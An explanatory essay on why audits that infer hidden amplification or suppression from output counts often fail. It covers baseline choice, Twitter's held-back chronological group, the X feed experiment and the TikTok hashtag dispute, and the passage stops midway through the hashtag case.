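# Why audits that infer hidden amplification or suppression from output counts often fail

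## What an output-ratio audit is and the argument it makes

A curation system is software that selects, ranks or composes what a person sees, such as a social media feed, search engine, spam filter or chatbot. The companies that run these systems rarely explain a particular choice, so anyone who suspects a feed of secretly promoting one side of a dispute, or a search engine of burying the other, has little evidence except what appears on the screen. An output-ratio audit is an outside test that counts a system's outputs, compares the counts between topics, sides or systems, and infers hidden treatment from the difference. People have run such tests on material ranging from hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram to chatbots' answers about politics.

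The word "audit" here comes from social science, not accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development devised field tests for racial discrimination in housing. In a later version, researchers send employers résumés of equal quality, some under the name "Emily" and some under the name "Lakisha", and compare the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. Christian Sandvig told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the method is attractive because it works without the tester ever seeing inside the landlord's brain (testimony on openparliament.ca).

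In a résumé test, the researcher writes both résumés and randomly decides which employer gets which, so the two applicants are equally qualified by design. An output-ratio audit usually lacks this control. Nobody makes the two sides of a political dispute equal before counting how often a feed shows each of them, so the auditor has to argue that they were equal, or unequal by a known amount, and that argument can fail at several points.

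### Why outsiders count outputs, and how they collect them

Auditors count outputs mostly out of necessity. Companies guard their ranking systems as trade secrets, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes outsiders as usually having black-box access, meaning they can choose inputs and observe outputs. Sandvig and colleagues argued that publishing a ranking algorithm would help spammers game it, and that someone who read the code might still be unable to predict its behaviour, which depends on the personal data it runs on. X has published much of the code behind its feed, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places where tracing the code leads outside the release. Of the 176 peer-reviewed platform audits that *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed,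 only one read source code.

The most common way to collect outputs is scraping, in which a script sends queries or page requests to a site and records what comes back. A journalist at The Atlantic used a script to go through Netflix's web addresses and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Researchers' programs can also request data through an interface the company provides. This is tidier than scraping, but the company decides which data to release, and they may differ from what users see on the site.

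Feeds adapt to the person reading them, so auditors also use sock-puppet accounts, in which a researcher or script imitates a user and records what the system shows. Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 of them on X in November 2024, using a language model to choose what each account liked or followed, and logged more than 200,000 exposures to posts. Real people can also supply the data. Some install a browser extension that records their feed, and people in the European Union can request their own data from a platform and donate it to researchers. The news outlet The Markup paid more than 2,000 Americans to use a browser that captured what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Such participants are seldom a representative sample of users. To audit a chatbot, auditors usually send a fixed list of prompts, often many times over, and sort the answers.

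In the review by Urman and colleagues, 87 studies scraped data without imitating any particular kind of user, 48 scraped data while imitating one, and 32 relied on recruited people. Any of these methods can supply data for a careful experiment. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, paired simulated minors with simulated adults on TikTok and matched each pair on interests, gender, location and time period, which comes close to the résumé test. An audit is an output-ratio audit if, after collecting the data, it infers hidden treatment from a lopsided count.

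### Amplification and suppression

That conclusion is usually called amplification or suppression. A system amplifies something when it shows it more than a baseline would have, and suppresses it when it shows it less. The baseline is the alternative with which the auditor compares the system's output, such as a chronological feed. Without a baseline the words have no definite meaning, a point that *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024) makes about the concept of amplification. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, doubted for a similar reason that the term belongs in legislation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* traces the problem to disagreement about which parts of a platform count as "the algorithm" and what a neutral baseline would be.

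Two studies of the same platform use "amplification" to mean different things. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Twitter's own experiment, compared the users in a treatment group who lingered on a set of tweets with those in a control group who did so, day by day and country by country. Amplification there means the effect of whatever differed between the two groups. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) uses monitoring accounts on X during that year's US presidential election, and its "mean amplification ratio" compares accounts that lean left or right with accounts that follow neither side in particular. For left-leaning accounts, the study takes the average number of times a person's posts appear per 1,000 tweets in their timelines, adds one, divides by the same figure for the balanced timelines plus one, and subtracts one. (Adding one keeps the ratio defined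 when a count is zero.) Someone who appears 9 times per 1,000 in left-leaning timelines and 4 times in balanced ones scores 10/5 − 1, or 100 per cent amplification. This ratio measures how much more one type of user sees of a person than another type does, not how much that person would have appeared without any ranking.

"Suppression" similarly has a relative sense and a deliberate one. Users who complain of shadow banning, meaning sanctions that those affected cannot detect, are usually accusing the company of a deliberate act. Leerssen's *An end to shadow banning?* answers the objection that demotion is purely relative by defining it as an adjustment the platform makes to a post's relevance score after calculating that score, largely from predicted engagement. A post that simply scored badly has not been demoted by that definition, though it may well have been by the baseline definition.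 Output counts bear on the relative sense, but newspaper accusations tend to be about deliberate suppression.

### Five claims of rising strength

Suppose people disagree over whether a city should build a new airport, and an auditor studies how a video app treats the dispute. The auditor could make any of five claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest claim is that an output can occur. For example, a screenshot can prove that the app showed somebody a video praising the airport. Sandvig and colleagues warned against making much of this, since a single recommendation might appear for many reasons. The next claim is that such videos occur at some rate, say 60 in every 100 that the app returns. A rate needs a sampling frame, the list of queries, accounts, items or times from which the audit draws its sample, because the percentage describes only that list.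 A stronger claim is that the rate differs between groups, for example that videos for the airport turn up ten times as often as videos against it. This requires two rates measured in the same way.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) recommends scraping for descriptive statements and comparisons, but warns that it does not suit questions of cause. Scraping also cannot separate the effects of the ranking system from those of moderation rules or human reviewers, all of which shape the same page.

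The fourth claim is that the system causes the gap, so the gap would shrink or vanish under the baseline. Testing this requires a comparison that holds other factors constant. In *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?*, Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues (2025) say that a study must specify the outcome, the treatment, a baseline and the confounders before it can measure such an effect. Confounders are factors that affect the output count and also differ between the things compared. They distinguish this "risk-measuring" work from "risk-uncovering" work, in which users or journalists follow up an oddity and reveal an unknown problem. Uncovering is valuable and often has to come first, but an output-ratio audit runs into difficulty when its makers present an oddity they have uncovered as a measured effect.

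The strongest claim is that someone intended the result, but a system can cause a skewed pattern that nobody wanted. In 2012 a group of YouTube uploaders found that they could gain viewers by marking videos with suggestive thumbnails as "responses" to popular topical clips. Sandvig and colleagues pointed out that a recommender could therefore end up linking political news to cleavage without any ill intent from its designers, but they still thought the pattern deserved scrutiny. Sandvig also said in the testimony that an auditor may only need to detect a harm and tell the company to fix it, which requires no finding about motive.

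Sometimes the accusation of intent is right. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents across the United States used to look up flights on many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American Airlines flight that was much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and the airline's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the preferential display of its own flights was the competitive reason for creating the system. The inference from outputs succeeded because agents knew the supply, since they could see the better flights on offer, and had a baseline, since hardly anyone would dispute that a shorter, cheaper flight should come first. Those conditions seldom hold for a feed. Even with both in place, it took Crandall's testimony to settle the question of intent.

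### The argument, premise by premise

Published accusations often move from the difference in rates to the intention in a paragraph or two. Written out in full, the reasoning usually runs like this:

1. Outputs of one kind are *r* times as frequent as outputs of another.
2. Without intervention the ratio would be *r*₀.
3. Supply, users, sampling, wording and chance do not explain the gap between *r* and *r*₀.
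4. So the system intervened.
5. So someone meant it to.

The first step is a count, and auditors tend to take the most care over it. The second step depends on *r*₀, which describes a situation that nobody observed. An auditor has to take *r*₀ from another source, such as an opinion poll, a rival platform or a chronological feed, and each source brings its own assumptions.

The third step is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on how complete the list of alternative explanations is and whether the auditors have the data to rule each one out. One team scraped the job platforms TaskRabbit and Fiverr to see whether workers' race and gender correlated with their position in search results. The Ada Lovelace Institute reports that the researchers on one such study could not get location data. Customers may reasonably prefer workers who live nearby, and in segregated areas distance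 correlates with race, so distance might have produced part of any racial gap. Differences in the available content cause the same problem at a larger scale. Urman and colleagues observe that an identical algorithm will return different results in different countries because it selects from a different pool of content in each.

The fourth step follows if the first three hold, though "the system" may then mean a ranking model, a moderation rule or a human team. The fifth does not follow from them, because a deliberate setting and a side effect can produce the same counts. Each later section tests one of these steps, beginning with *r*₀. If a step fails, the audit no longer supports its conclusion, but the airport's opponents could still be right about the app.

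### What a ratio is made of

The third step becomes easier to examine once the ratio is in pieces. The number of airport videos that an auditor records on one side of the dispute depends on four things: how many videos exist, how strongly users' own choices draw each one into view, how far the system raises or lowers it relative to the baseline, and what share of the videos on display the auditor's method catches and labels correctly. Multiply the four and the result is the expected count. Dividing the count for one side by the count for the other gives

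observed ratio = supply ratio × interest ratio × treatment ratio × detection ratio

Anything that affects both sides by the same proportion cancels out of the ratio. A scraper that misses half of each side's videos leaves the ratio unchanged, but missing a larger share of one side's videos distorts it, as does uneven labelling. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes an auditor who labels scraped faces with off-the-shelf software and so introduces a bias unrelated to the system under audit.

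In the invented dispute, the auditor finds ten videos for the airport to every one against. In a poll, supporters outnumber opponents two to one, so the auditor expects the same ratio among videos. The observed ratio is five times the expected one, and the headline is that the app suppresses opponents fivefold.

A ratio of nearly 10:1 could also arise if the app treated both sides alike. Suppose supporters have the better-funded campaign and post 1.7 times as many videos per head as opponents. Suppose also that the app's users are young and watch supporters' videos to the end 1.7 times as often, so that even the baseline feed would carry more of them. Finally, suppose opponents call the project by a nickname missing from the auditor's search terms, so the search catches 85 per cent of supporters' videos and 50 per cent of opponents', which adds another factor of 1.7. The three factors multiply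 to about 4.9, and combined with the poll's 2:1 they produce the observed ratio.

Many mixtures of components could also produce the factor of five. The table shows four, all of which would result in the same 10:1 ratio. Each figure in the table is the factor by which a component exceeds what the auditor allowed for.

| What happened | Supply | Interest | Treatment | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
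| The app suppresses opponents fivefold | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The app treats both sides alike | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1 | 1.71 | 5 |
| Opponents post less, and the app also suppresses them | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 5 |
| The app favours the opponents | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The last row shows that the headline figure may not even be a lower bound on the system's bias. If the innocent factors are large enough, a system that favors one side can produce a count that favors the other.

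How much an auditor can conclude also depends on how precisely they know supply, interest and detection. An auditor who knows each only to within a factor of 1.71 cannot rule out that together they explain the whole fivefold gap. If the auditor knows each to within a factor of 1.2, the three can explain a gap of at most about 1.7, and a factor of five would be strong evidence of treatment. Bigger gaps are harder to explain away, though perhaps less so than they look. A hundredfold gap needs three factors of about 4.6, and supply alone can differ between two topics by far more than that.

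The formula leaves out chance and the ways its factors influence one another. Actual counts vary by chance around the expected ones, so a small sample can show 10:1 when the factors multiply to 6:1. Morosini and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a user's history shapes the recommendations and the recommendations shape the history, so part of what an auditor counts as interest may be the result of earlier treatment. Supply can also depend on earlier treatment, if people make more of whatever the system has been spreading. Over a long enough period, the line between innocent factors and treatment becomes a matter of definition, which is another reason to state the baseline first.

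No survey shows what share of output-ratio audits fail. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), the first systematic review of algorithm audits, sorts them by the kind of misbehaviour they looked for. Urman and colleagues coded 176 studies for platform, problem, method, country and language, but not for whether their conclusions held up. Panigutti and colleagues classified study designs. The two papers that come closest to testing the audits themselves cover only sock-puppet audits, and neither gives a failure rate for audits that rest on output ratios. Mosnar and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, studied whether existing sock-puppet audits of that platform are reproducible. *Auditing the audits* uses a simulated Twitter-like platform to examine how a sock puppet's number of friends and session length affect what an audit finds. The case against output-ratio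 audits therefore rests on documented disputes, which can explain how the inference fails but not how often.

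## Amplified compared with what: choosing a baseline

The ratio *r*₀ is the one an auditor would have counted if the system had not intervened. But an app with thousands of new videos has to choose the dozen a user has time to watch, and any rule for choosing, even showing the newest first, favours some videos over others. The auditor therefore has to say which rule is the baseline, and the audit's result can depend on that choice.

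Suppose Ana uses the video app in the airport dispute. She follows a pro-airport campaign that posts 20 videos a day and a residents' group that opposes the airport and posts four. In one sitting, the app shows her 12 videos about the airport, eight from supporters and four from opponents. The table compares this feed with five baselines, using invented figures.

| Baseline | Supporters' videos | Opponents' videos | Amplification of opponents in Ana's feed |
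|---|---|---|---|
| Newest videos from accounts she follows | 10 | 2 | +100% |
| Random draw from videos the app considered for her | 9 | 3 | +33% |
| The mix of everything posted on the app | 8 | 4 | 0% |
| What a rival app shows her | 7 | 5 | −20% |
| The mix she says she wants | 6 | 6 | −33% |

Ana's feed is the same in every row. One newspaper could report that the app doubles opponents' visibility and another that it cuts their visibility by a third, and both would have the arithmetic right. Choosing a baseline means accepting certain things as legitimate reasons for one side to appear more often and attributing any further difference to the system.

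### What each baseline treats as neutral

A chronological baseline takes as given whom people follow and how often those accounts post. Ana's two accounts post 24 videos a day between them, 20 from the campaign, so the newest 12 will usually include about ten from the campaign and two from the residents, whatever she thinks of either account. If the campaign doubled its output to 40 videos a day, the residents' share of a chronological feed would fall to about one video in 12. If the app still showed Ana four of the residents' videos, its amplification of them, measured against this baseline, would rise from 100 per cent to about 267 per cent, even though the app had not changed.

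Real ranking systems may dampen this advantage. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to Italian users' retweets of politicians and news outlets on Twitter between 2018 and 2022. In the fitted model, an account's visibility rose less than proportionally with the number of its posts. This evidence is indirect, because the study inferred what people saw from what they retweeted. If the model is right, a party that posts constantly could look suppressed next to a chronological baseline simply because the ranking system gave less weight to volume. Stray and colleagues also point out that a chronological feed has no defence against spam, and that on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new item would be close to useless, so there is hardly a chronological baseline to compare against.

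Users find accounts to follow through search, suggestions and the ranked feed, so a chronological feed of the accounts they follow also reflects earlier ranking. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich simulated this effect with 100 accounts whose interests all came from the same distribution. In each round, the system showed users the posts closest to their interests, but boosted some accounts regardless of relevance. Users had a 5 per cent chance of following each account they saw. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compared the boosted accounts' exposure in the ranked feed with that in a chronological one.

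When the boost stayed the same throughout, the comparison showed no amplification, however large the boost, because the favoured accounts had gained so many followers that the chronological feed favoured them equally. When the system was fair for the first 50 rounds, the same comparison easily detected a large boost, with the favoured accounts getting about four times their chronological exposure. When a strong boost gave way to a weak one, the favoured accounts looked suppressed. Real people do not follow accounts at random, so the size of the error on a real platform could be quite different. But if past ranking favoured a group, a chronological baseline will tend to understate how much that group is amplified.

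A random draw inherits any imbalance in its pool of candidates, even though it sounds more impartial. Large recommendation systems usually gather candidates with a method that takes little compute, then rank only those candidates with one that takes more. Suppose 100 users have one free slot each, and each user's candidates are the same celebrity and a different small account. A random choice gives the celebrity about 50 appearances and each small account half an appearance on average. If every user finds their small account more relevant, ranking by relevance gives each small account one appearance and the celebrity none. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022) reports this effect in recommender systems, where shuffling an unbalanced pool of candidates can produce more inequality than ranking it.

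Using what people say they want as the baseline treats their considered opinions as neutral. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, took this approach with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed, shuffled them, and asked about each one, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it. Participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (by 0.18). The researchers then built another timeline for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see.

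This preferred timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from having fewer tweets from the other political side. An auditor who took users' wishes as the baseline would therefore find that Twitter amplified people's political opponents, and readers would disagree about whether that is a fault or a form of balance. The researchers also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so a preference-based feed drawn from the whole platform might look different.

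An audit that uses the mix of everything posted as its baseline takes the supply as given, so a side can raise its own expected share by uploading a thousand copies of one video. A rival app is an even looser baseline, because the audit then takes that app's users, content and ranking as given.

### Twitter's held-back group

Twitter had a baseline that outsiders can rarely get. When it introduced machine-learned ranking of the home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of accounts on the old chronological version. Another random 4 per cent formed the treatment group and got the ranked timeline like everybody else. The chronological group still had nearly two million daily active accounts when the company's researchers used it for *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, published in PNAS in 2022.

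The study defines the reach of a set of tweets as the number of people who encountered at least one of them on a given day. An encounter means that at least half of the tweet stayed on screen for half a second. If *T* is the reach in the treatment group and *C* the reach in the held-back group, then

amplification = ((*T* + 1) / (4*C* + 4) − 1) × 100%

The calculation adds one to each group's count and multiplies the held-back figure by four, because the treatment group is four times as large. If 800 treated users and 100 held-back users saw a party's tweets, the amplification is 801/404 − 1, or about 98 per cent. An amplification of zero means that users in both groups were equally likely to see the tweets.

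The researchers applied this to tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between 1 April and 15 August 2020. The figures for all the major parties were above zero, and some were above 200 per cent, or more than three times the chronological reach. These figures do not show that Twitter favoured politicians over other people, because many kinds of tweet could have reached more people in the ranked timeline. That timeline included some tweets from accounts that users did not follow, and Twitter's own experiments, cited by Milli and colleagues, found that it kept people on the platform longer. Comparing two parties is more informative because an increase that applies equally to both does not create a difference between them.

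For each country the study compared the largest mainstream party on the left with its counterpart on the right. In Canada the ranked timeline amplified the Liberals by 43 per cent and the Conservatives by 167 per cent. In the United Kingdom it amplified Labour by 112 per cent and the Conservatives by 176 per cent. The right-wing party was also amplified more in the United States, Japan, France and Spain, by a statistically significant margin. Only Germany showed no significant difference, between the Social Democrats and the Christian Democrats. The pattern did not simply reflect who was in power, since the Conservatives governed in Britain but were in opposition in Canada. Far-left and far-right parties generally got less amplification than moderate parties in the same country.

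The results differed when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately. Some politicians had amplification as high as 400 per cent, while others had values below zero. In the countries where the study reports this comparison (the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada), it found no statistically significant link between a politician's amplification and party.

Both results can be true because audiences overlap. In a hypothetical case with two parties of two politicians each, ranking doubles every politician's reach from 100 people to 200, after the groups are adjusted to equal size, so each politician has an amplification of 100 per cent. In Party A, both politicians reach the same 100 people on chronological timelines, but ranking shows them to separate audiences of 200, so the party's reach rises from 100 to 400, an amplification of 300 per cent. In Party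 B, the politicians reach separate audiences of 100 on chronological timelines, but ranking shows both of them to the same 200 people, so the party's reach stays at 200 and its amplification is zero.

The two measures also weight people differently. A few very visible politicians can dominate a party's total, whereas the comparison of individuals counts an obscure backbencher as much as a party leader. The party figure suits someone worried about how many voters hear from each party, while the individual one suits a backbencher who wonders whether the ranking penalizes her for her affiliation. The lack of a significant link among individuals is also weaker evidence than it may sound, because politicians within each party varied so widely that the comparison could have missed a modest party effect.

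Although the study chose its baseline group at random, Twitter's algorithms and moderation still affected what that group saw. The ranking reached these held-back users indirectly, through tweets that users of the ranked timeline had retweeted, and the researchers expected this to shrink the measured differences. Held-back users also still received personalised search results and suggestions of accounts to follow, and Twitter's moderation rules applied to both groups. If Twitter had hidden half of one party's tweets from everyone, the amplification ratio might hardly have changed, because the party would have lost reach in both groups.

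The results also depended on which of two independent media bias ratings the researchers used to classify tweets linking to American news sites. With ratings from AllSides, the ranking amplified the partisan right slightly more than the partisan left. With ratings from Ad Fontes Media, the partisan left had unusually low amplification, 10.5 per cent, and most of the other categories differed little.

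An average over a whole country can also hide differences between readers, because a ranking system can amplify an account for one reader and suppress it for another. A single figure therefore depends on whose timelines the auditor averages. In the *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, the ranking raised the visibility of far-left friends by about 22 per cent for far-left participants, though with only 51 such people the margin of error ran from 5 to 43 per cent. For participants on the left and centre-left, it seemed to lower the visibility of friends further left than they were by about 10 per cent, but the margin of error included zero.

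None of this explains why the Conservatives gained more than the Liberals. The models behind the timeline predicted whether a user would like, retweet or reply to a tweet, and angry replies counted as replies. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* suggests that users who ridicule a politician's tweet may be promoting it. A ranking system with no information about parties could then favour whichever side attracted more mockery.

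### Switching X's algorithm on and off

By the summer of 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a "For you" tab, which ranks posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow, and a chronological "Following" tab. This let outsiders run an experiment without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to keep to a feed assigned at random. The assignment lasted about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

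Before the study, 76 per cent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The study assigned feeds regardless of prior use, so it contains two experiments. Each compares participants who switched feeds with those who stayed, one among people who began on the chronological feed and the other among people who began on the algorithmic feed.

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds, and the researchers used a language model to label the posts. Posts in the algorithmic feed were far more popular, averaging 13,212 likes against 2,781 in the chronological feed, and more of them were entertainment. News organisations' posts made up 11 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 27 per cent of the chronological feed, while political activists' posts made up 27 per cent of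 the algorithmic feed and 22 per cent of the chronological feed.

An output-ratio audit of the algorithmic feed alone would have gone wrong here. Liberal posts made up 33.0 per cent of the feed and conservative posts 17.1 per cent, which an auditor expecting equal shares could have reported as a bias towards liberals. But Democrats outnumbered Republicans in the study by more than two to one, and the same people's chronological feeds had an even higher ratio of liberal to conservative posts, 32.0 per cent to 14.6 per cent. When the researchers compared each user's two feeds, they found that the algorithm made conservative posts about 20 per cent more common and liberal posts about 3 per cent more common. The algorithm therefore reduced a liberal lead that already existed in the accounts people followed.

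Feeds can change without changing anyone's mind, so the researchers also measured opinions. The table gives the change from each switch in percentage points.

| Outcome after about seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
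| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the figures in the "on" column are statistically significant, and none in the "off" column are. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That is roughly the distance from the middle of the group to its 55th percentile, which is small for one person but not trivial for seven weeks on a different feed setting. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off detectably changed which party people identified with or how warmly they felt about the two parties.

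Chance is unlikely to explain the asymmetry. The "off" experiment had 3,759 participants, three times as many as the "on" experiment, so it would very probably have detected a change of the same size in the opposite direction. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people who switched the algorithm on began following conservative activists it had shown them, while people who switched it off kept the accounts they already followed and so kept seeing their posts. The researchers could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ in personality from those who kept the default, and react differently to the same posts. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the surveys did not measure traits such as a desire for control.

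A researcher who had run only the "off" experiment might have concluded that X's algorithm has no effect on political attitudes. A 2020 election experiment on Facebook and Instagram also detected no change in attitudes when it replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, but that result leaves open what the algorithms had done before. The two experiments on X answer different questions because they start from different baselines. Switching the algorithm off measures what happens over seven weeks when current users lose it, while switching it on comes closer to measuring how it affected them when they first encountered it. People who accuse a platform of having shaped opinion usually mean this initial effect.

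The chronological baseline also changed. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Lum and Lazovich had simulated this process, and here it appeared in real accounts. Comparing a person's two tabs today will therefore miss any influence the algorithm has already had on which accounts they follow.

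The same problem may affect the audit that Morosini and colleagues ran on X after the 2024 election, using AI-run accounts that browsed both tabs. Right-leaning posts, but not left-leaning ones, were significantly more common in the ranked tab than in the chronological one. But the accounts could follow users whose posts X had recommended to them, so X's recommendations may also have shaped the chronological tab. In that case, the true gap would be wider than the one measured.

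Twitter's held-back group avoided much of this difficulty because its members had never had a ranked home timeline, so they could not have found the accounts they followed through one. This kind of baseline is hard to create, since a company has to set the group aside before it introduces the ranking and then keep the group's timelines unranked for years.

The X experiment is strong evidence that the algorithm shifted users' political views, but it does not show whether the shift was intended. In an expert reaction in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. If so, the same design could push opinion leftward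 in another country.

### Is the word too ambiguous to use?

One feed can both amplify and suppress the same people, depending on the comparison, so perhaps the term should be abandoned. Stray and colleagues argued this for legislation in 2022, after finding three meanings in use. Some people mean that an item reached more users than it would have under another design. Others seem to mean only that the platform showed it. For example, a US bill called the JAMA Act referred to making information more prominent "with respect to other information", which showing anything does because screen space is limited. Still others mean that users saw something they had not asked for, or could not tell why they were seeing it. The proposed Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act leaned toward this meaning, and exempted feeds in chronological, alphabetical or random order because users can understand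 them.

A judge who settled on the comparison with another design would still have to pick the design and decide whether to count everyone who saw a headline or only those who clicked on it. She would also need a threshold, perhaps 10 per cent more viewers than under the baseline, and a way to classify every post on the platform as, say, health misinformation or not. Few companies keep a held-back group, so somebody would have to simulate the baseline, including how people would have behaved under it. The experts best able to do this often work for the platforms or closely with them. The objection is hard to answer when a statute uses the word "amplification" without defining it.

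In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) proposed the term "relative algorithmic amplification" for the change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. Anyone reporting such a figure would have to specify the content, baseline and period it covers, count how often people saw the content rather than how often they liked or shared it, and separate the algorithm's contribution from the users'. They concede that no baseline is neutral and suggest comparing more than two algorithms.

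Separating the algorithm's effect from users' behaviour is difficult because the two good methods measure different things. Milli and colleagues compared two timelines for the same person at the same moment, which holds behaviour constant but leaves the effects of past ranking in the baseline. Twitter's held-back group leaves fewer of those effects in the baseline, but by 2020 its members had spent four years with a different product, and part of the gap came from how people in each group had adapted. Stray and colleagues note that users in some experiments have taken three to six months to adjust to a new algorithm, which would make the seven-week experiment on X fairly short. Both methods are valid, but a long-run figure from one study and a snapshot from another estimate different quantities.

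Even with the same baseline, the ranking of accounts by amplification can depend on whether the counts are compared by subtraction or as ratios. The 2023 preprint of the 806-user study measured the amplification of individual accounts by subtracting the number of an author's tweets in chronological timelines from the number in ranked ones. Elon Musk had by far the largest difference. By this method, an account that appears 100 times in chronological timelines and 150 times in ranked ones gains 50, while an account that goes from one appearance to three gains two. As ratios, the gains are 50 per cent and 200 per cent, which reverses the order. Subtraction favours accounts that were already prominent, while ratios can make a few extra appearances by an obscure account look dramatic.

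Lum and Lazovich would drop the baseline rather than repair it. For content that is harmful in itself, they propose counting how many people see it, since any exposure is unwelcome whether or not an algorithm increased it. For disputes about fairness, they propose measuring how unequally a platform distributes attention between groups, along with how satisfied readers are. The proposal for harmful content avoids the problem of choosing a baseline, but the one for fairness does so only partly. A measure of inequality uses equal shares as its reference point, and people are often arguing about whether the two sides of a dispute deserve equal shares.

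An auditor can rely less on any one baseline by trying several that the parties to the dispute would accept and checking whether the result holds under each. The result for Ana's feed doesn't hold, because opponents come out ahead or behind depending on the baseline. The travel agents' complaint about SABRE would have held, because many of the favoured flights would have lost their place whether the system had sorted by price or by duration.

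## How much content there was to show: the TikTok and Instagram hashtag dispute

One of the baselines for Ana's feed was the mix of everything posted on the app. To use it, an auditor has to know how common a kind of content is in the pool the system selects from. Without this base rate, the auditor can infer little from an output count.

Suppose an audit of the airport dispute finds that the app showed its test accounts 30 supporting videos and three opposing ones. If users had posted 1,000 supporting videos and 100 opposing ones, the app showed 3 per cent of each, and the 10:1 ratio came entirely from what users posted. If users had posted 300 of each, the app showed 10 per cent of the supporting videos and 1 per cent of the opposing ones, which would be a serious imbalance. If they had posted 3,000 supporting videos and 30 opposing ones, the app was ten times as likely to show an opposing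 video as a supporting one, so it favoured the side that appears to be suppressed.

People outside the company see the 33 videos but not the pool, so auditors sometimes estimate the base rate from another platform. A research group did this with TikTok in December 2023, and politicians in Washington and Ottawa soon quoted its numbers.

### Sixty hashtags on two apps

TikTok belongs to ByteDance, a Chinese company, and American politicians had long worried that the Chinese government could use the app to shape what Americans see. After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, critics pointed out that pro-Palestinian hashtags were far more common on TikTok than pro-Israel ones. In a letter of 13 November, TikTok (2023) called blunt comparisons of hashtags "severely flawed" but also used one to defend itself. It noted that Instagram had 5.7 million posts tagged #FreePalestine and 214,000 tagged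 #standwithIsrael, and that Facebook had 11 million and 278,000, so the gap was not unique to TikTok.

The Network Contagion Research Institute, a group affiliated with Rutgers University that studies online threats, took up the same method and used it against TikTok. For the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), analysts chose 60 hashtags that were prominent on both platforms. Between 8 and 12 December they read off the total number of posts for each, using TikTok's tool for advertisers and Instagram's own hashtag pages, and divided the Instagram total by the TikTok one. From the sizes of the two user bases they expected Instagram to have 1.5 to 2 times as many posts. (The user numbers in the report, 2 billion and 1.5 billion, actually give a ratio of 1.3.)

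The table shows the ratios for groups of hashtags. The figures for popular culture and US politics come from Reason's critical article *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics*.

| Hashtags about | Instagram posts for each TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Popular culture (Taylor Swift, Drake, Spotify) | 2.2 |
| US politics (Trump, Biden, Black Lives Matter) | 2.6 |
| Support for the Palestinians | 1.3 |
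| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| The Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Support for Kashmir | less than 0.002 |

Some individual hashtags were even more lopsided. Instagram had 206 posts tagged #HongKongProtests for every one on TikTok, according to NBC News Clone's *TikTok's content on some political subjects aligns with the Chinese government*, a rewritten copy of an NBC News story. On Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, TikTok had over 600 times as many posts as Instagram. The institute counted Kashmiri independence among the causes that suit Beijing. It saw "a strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

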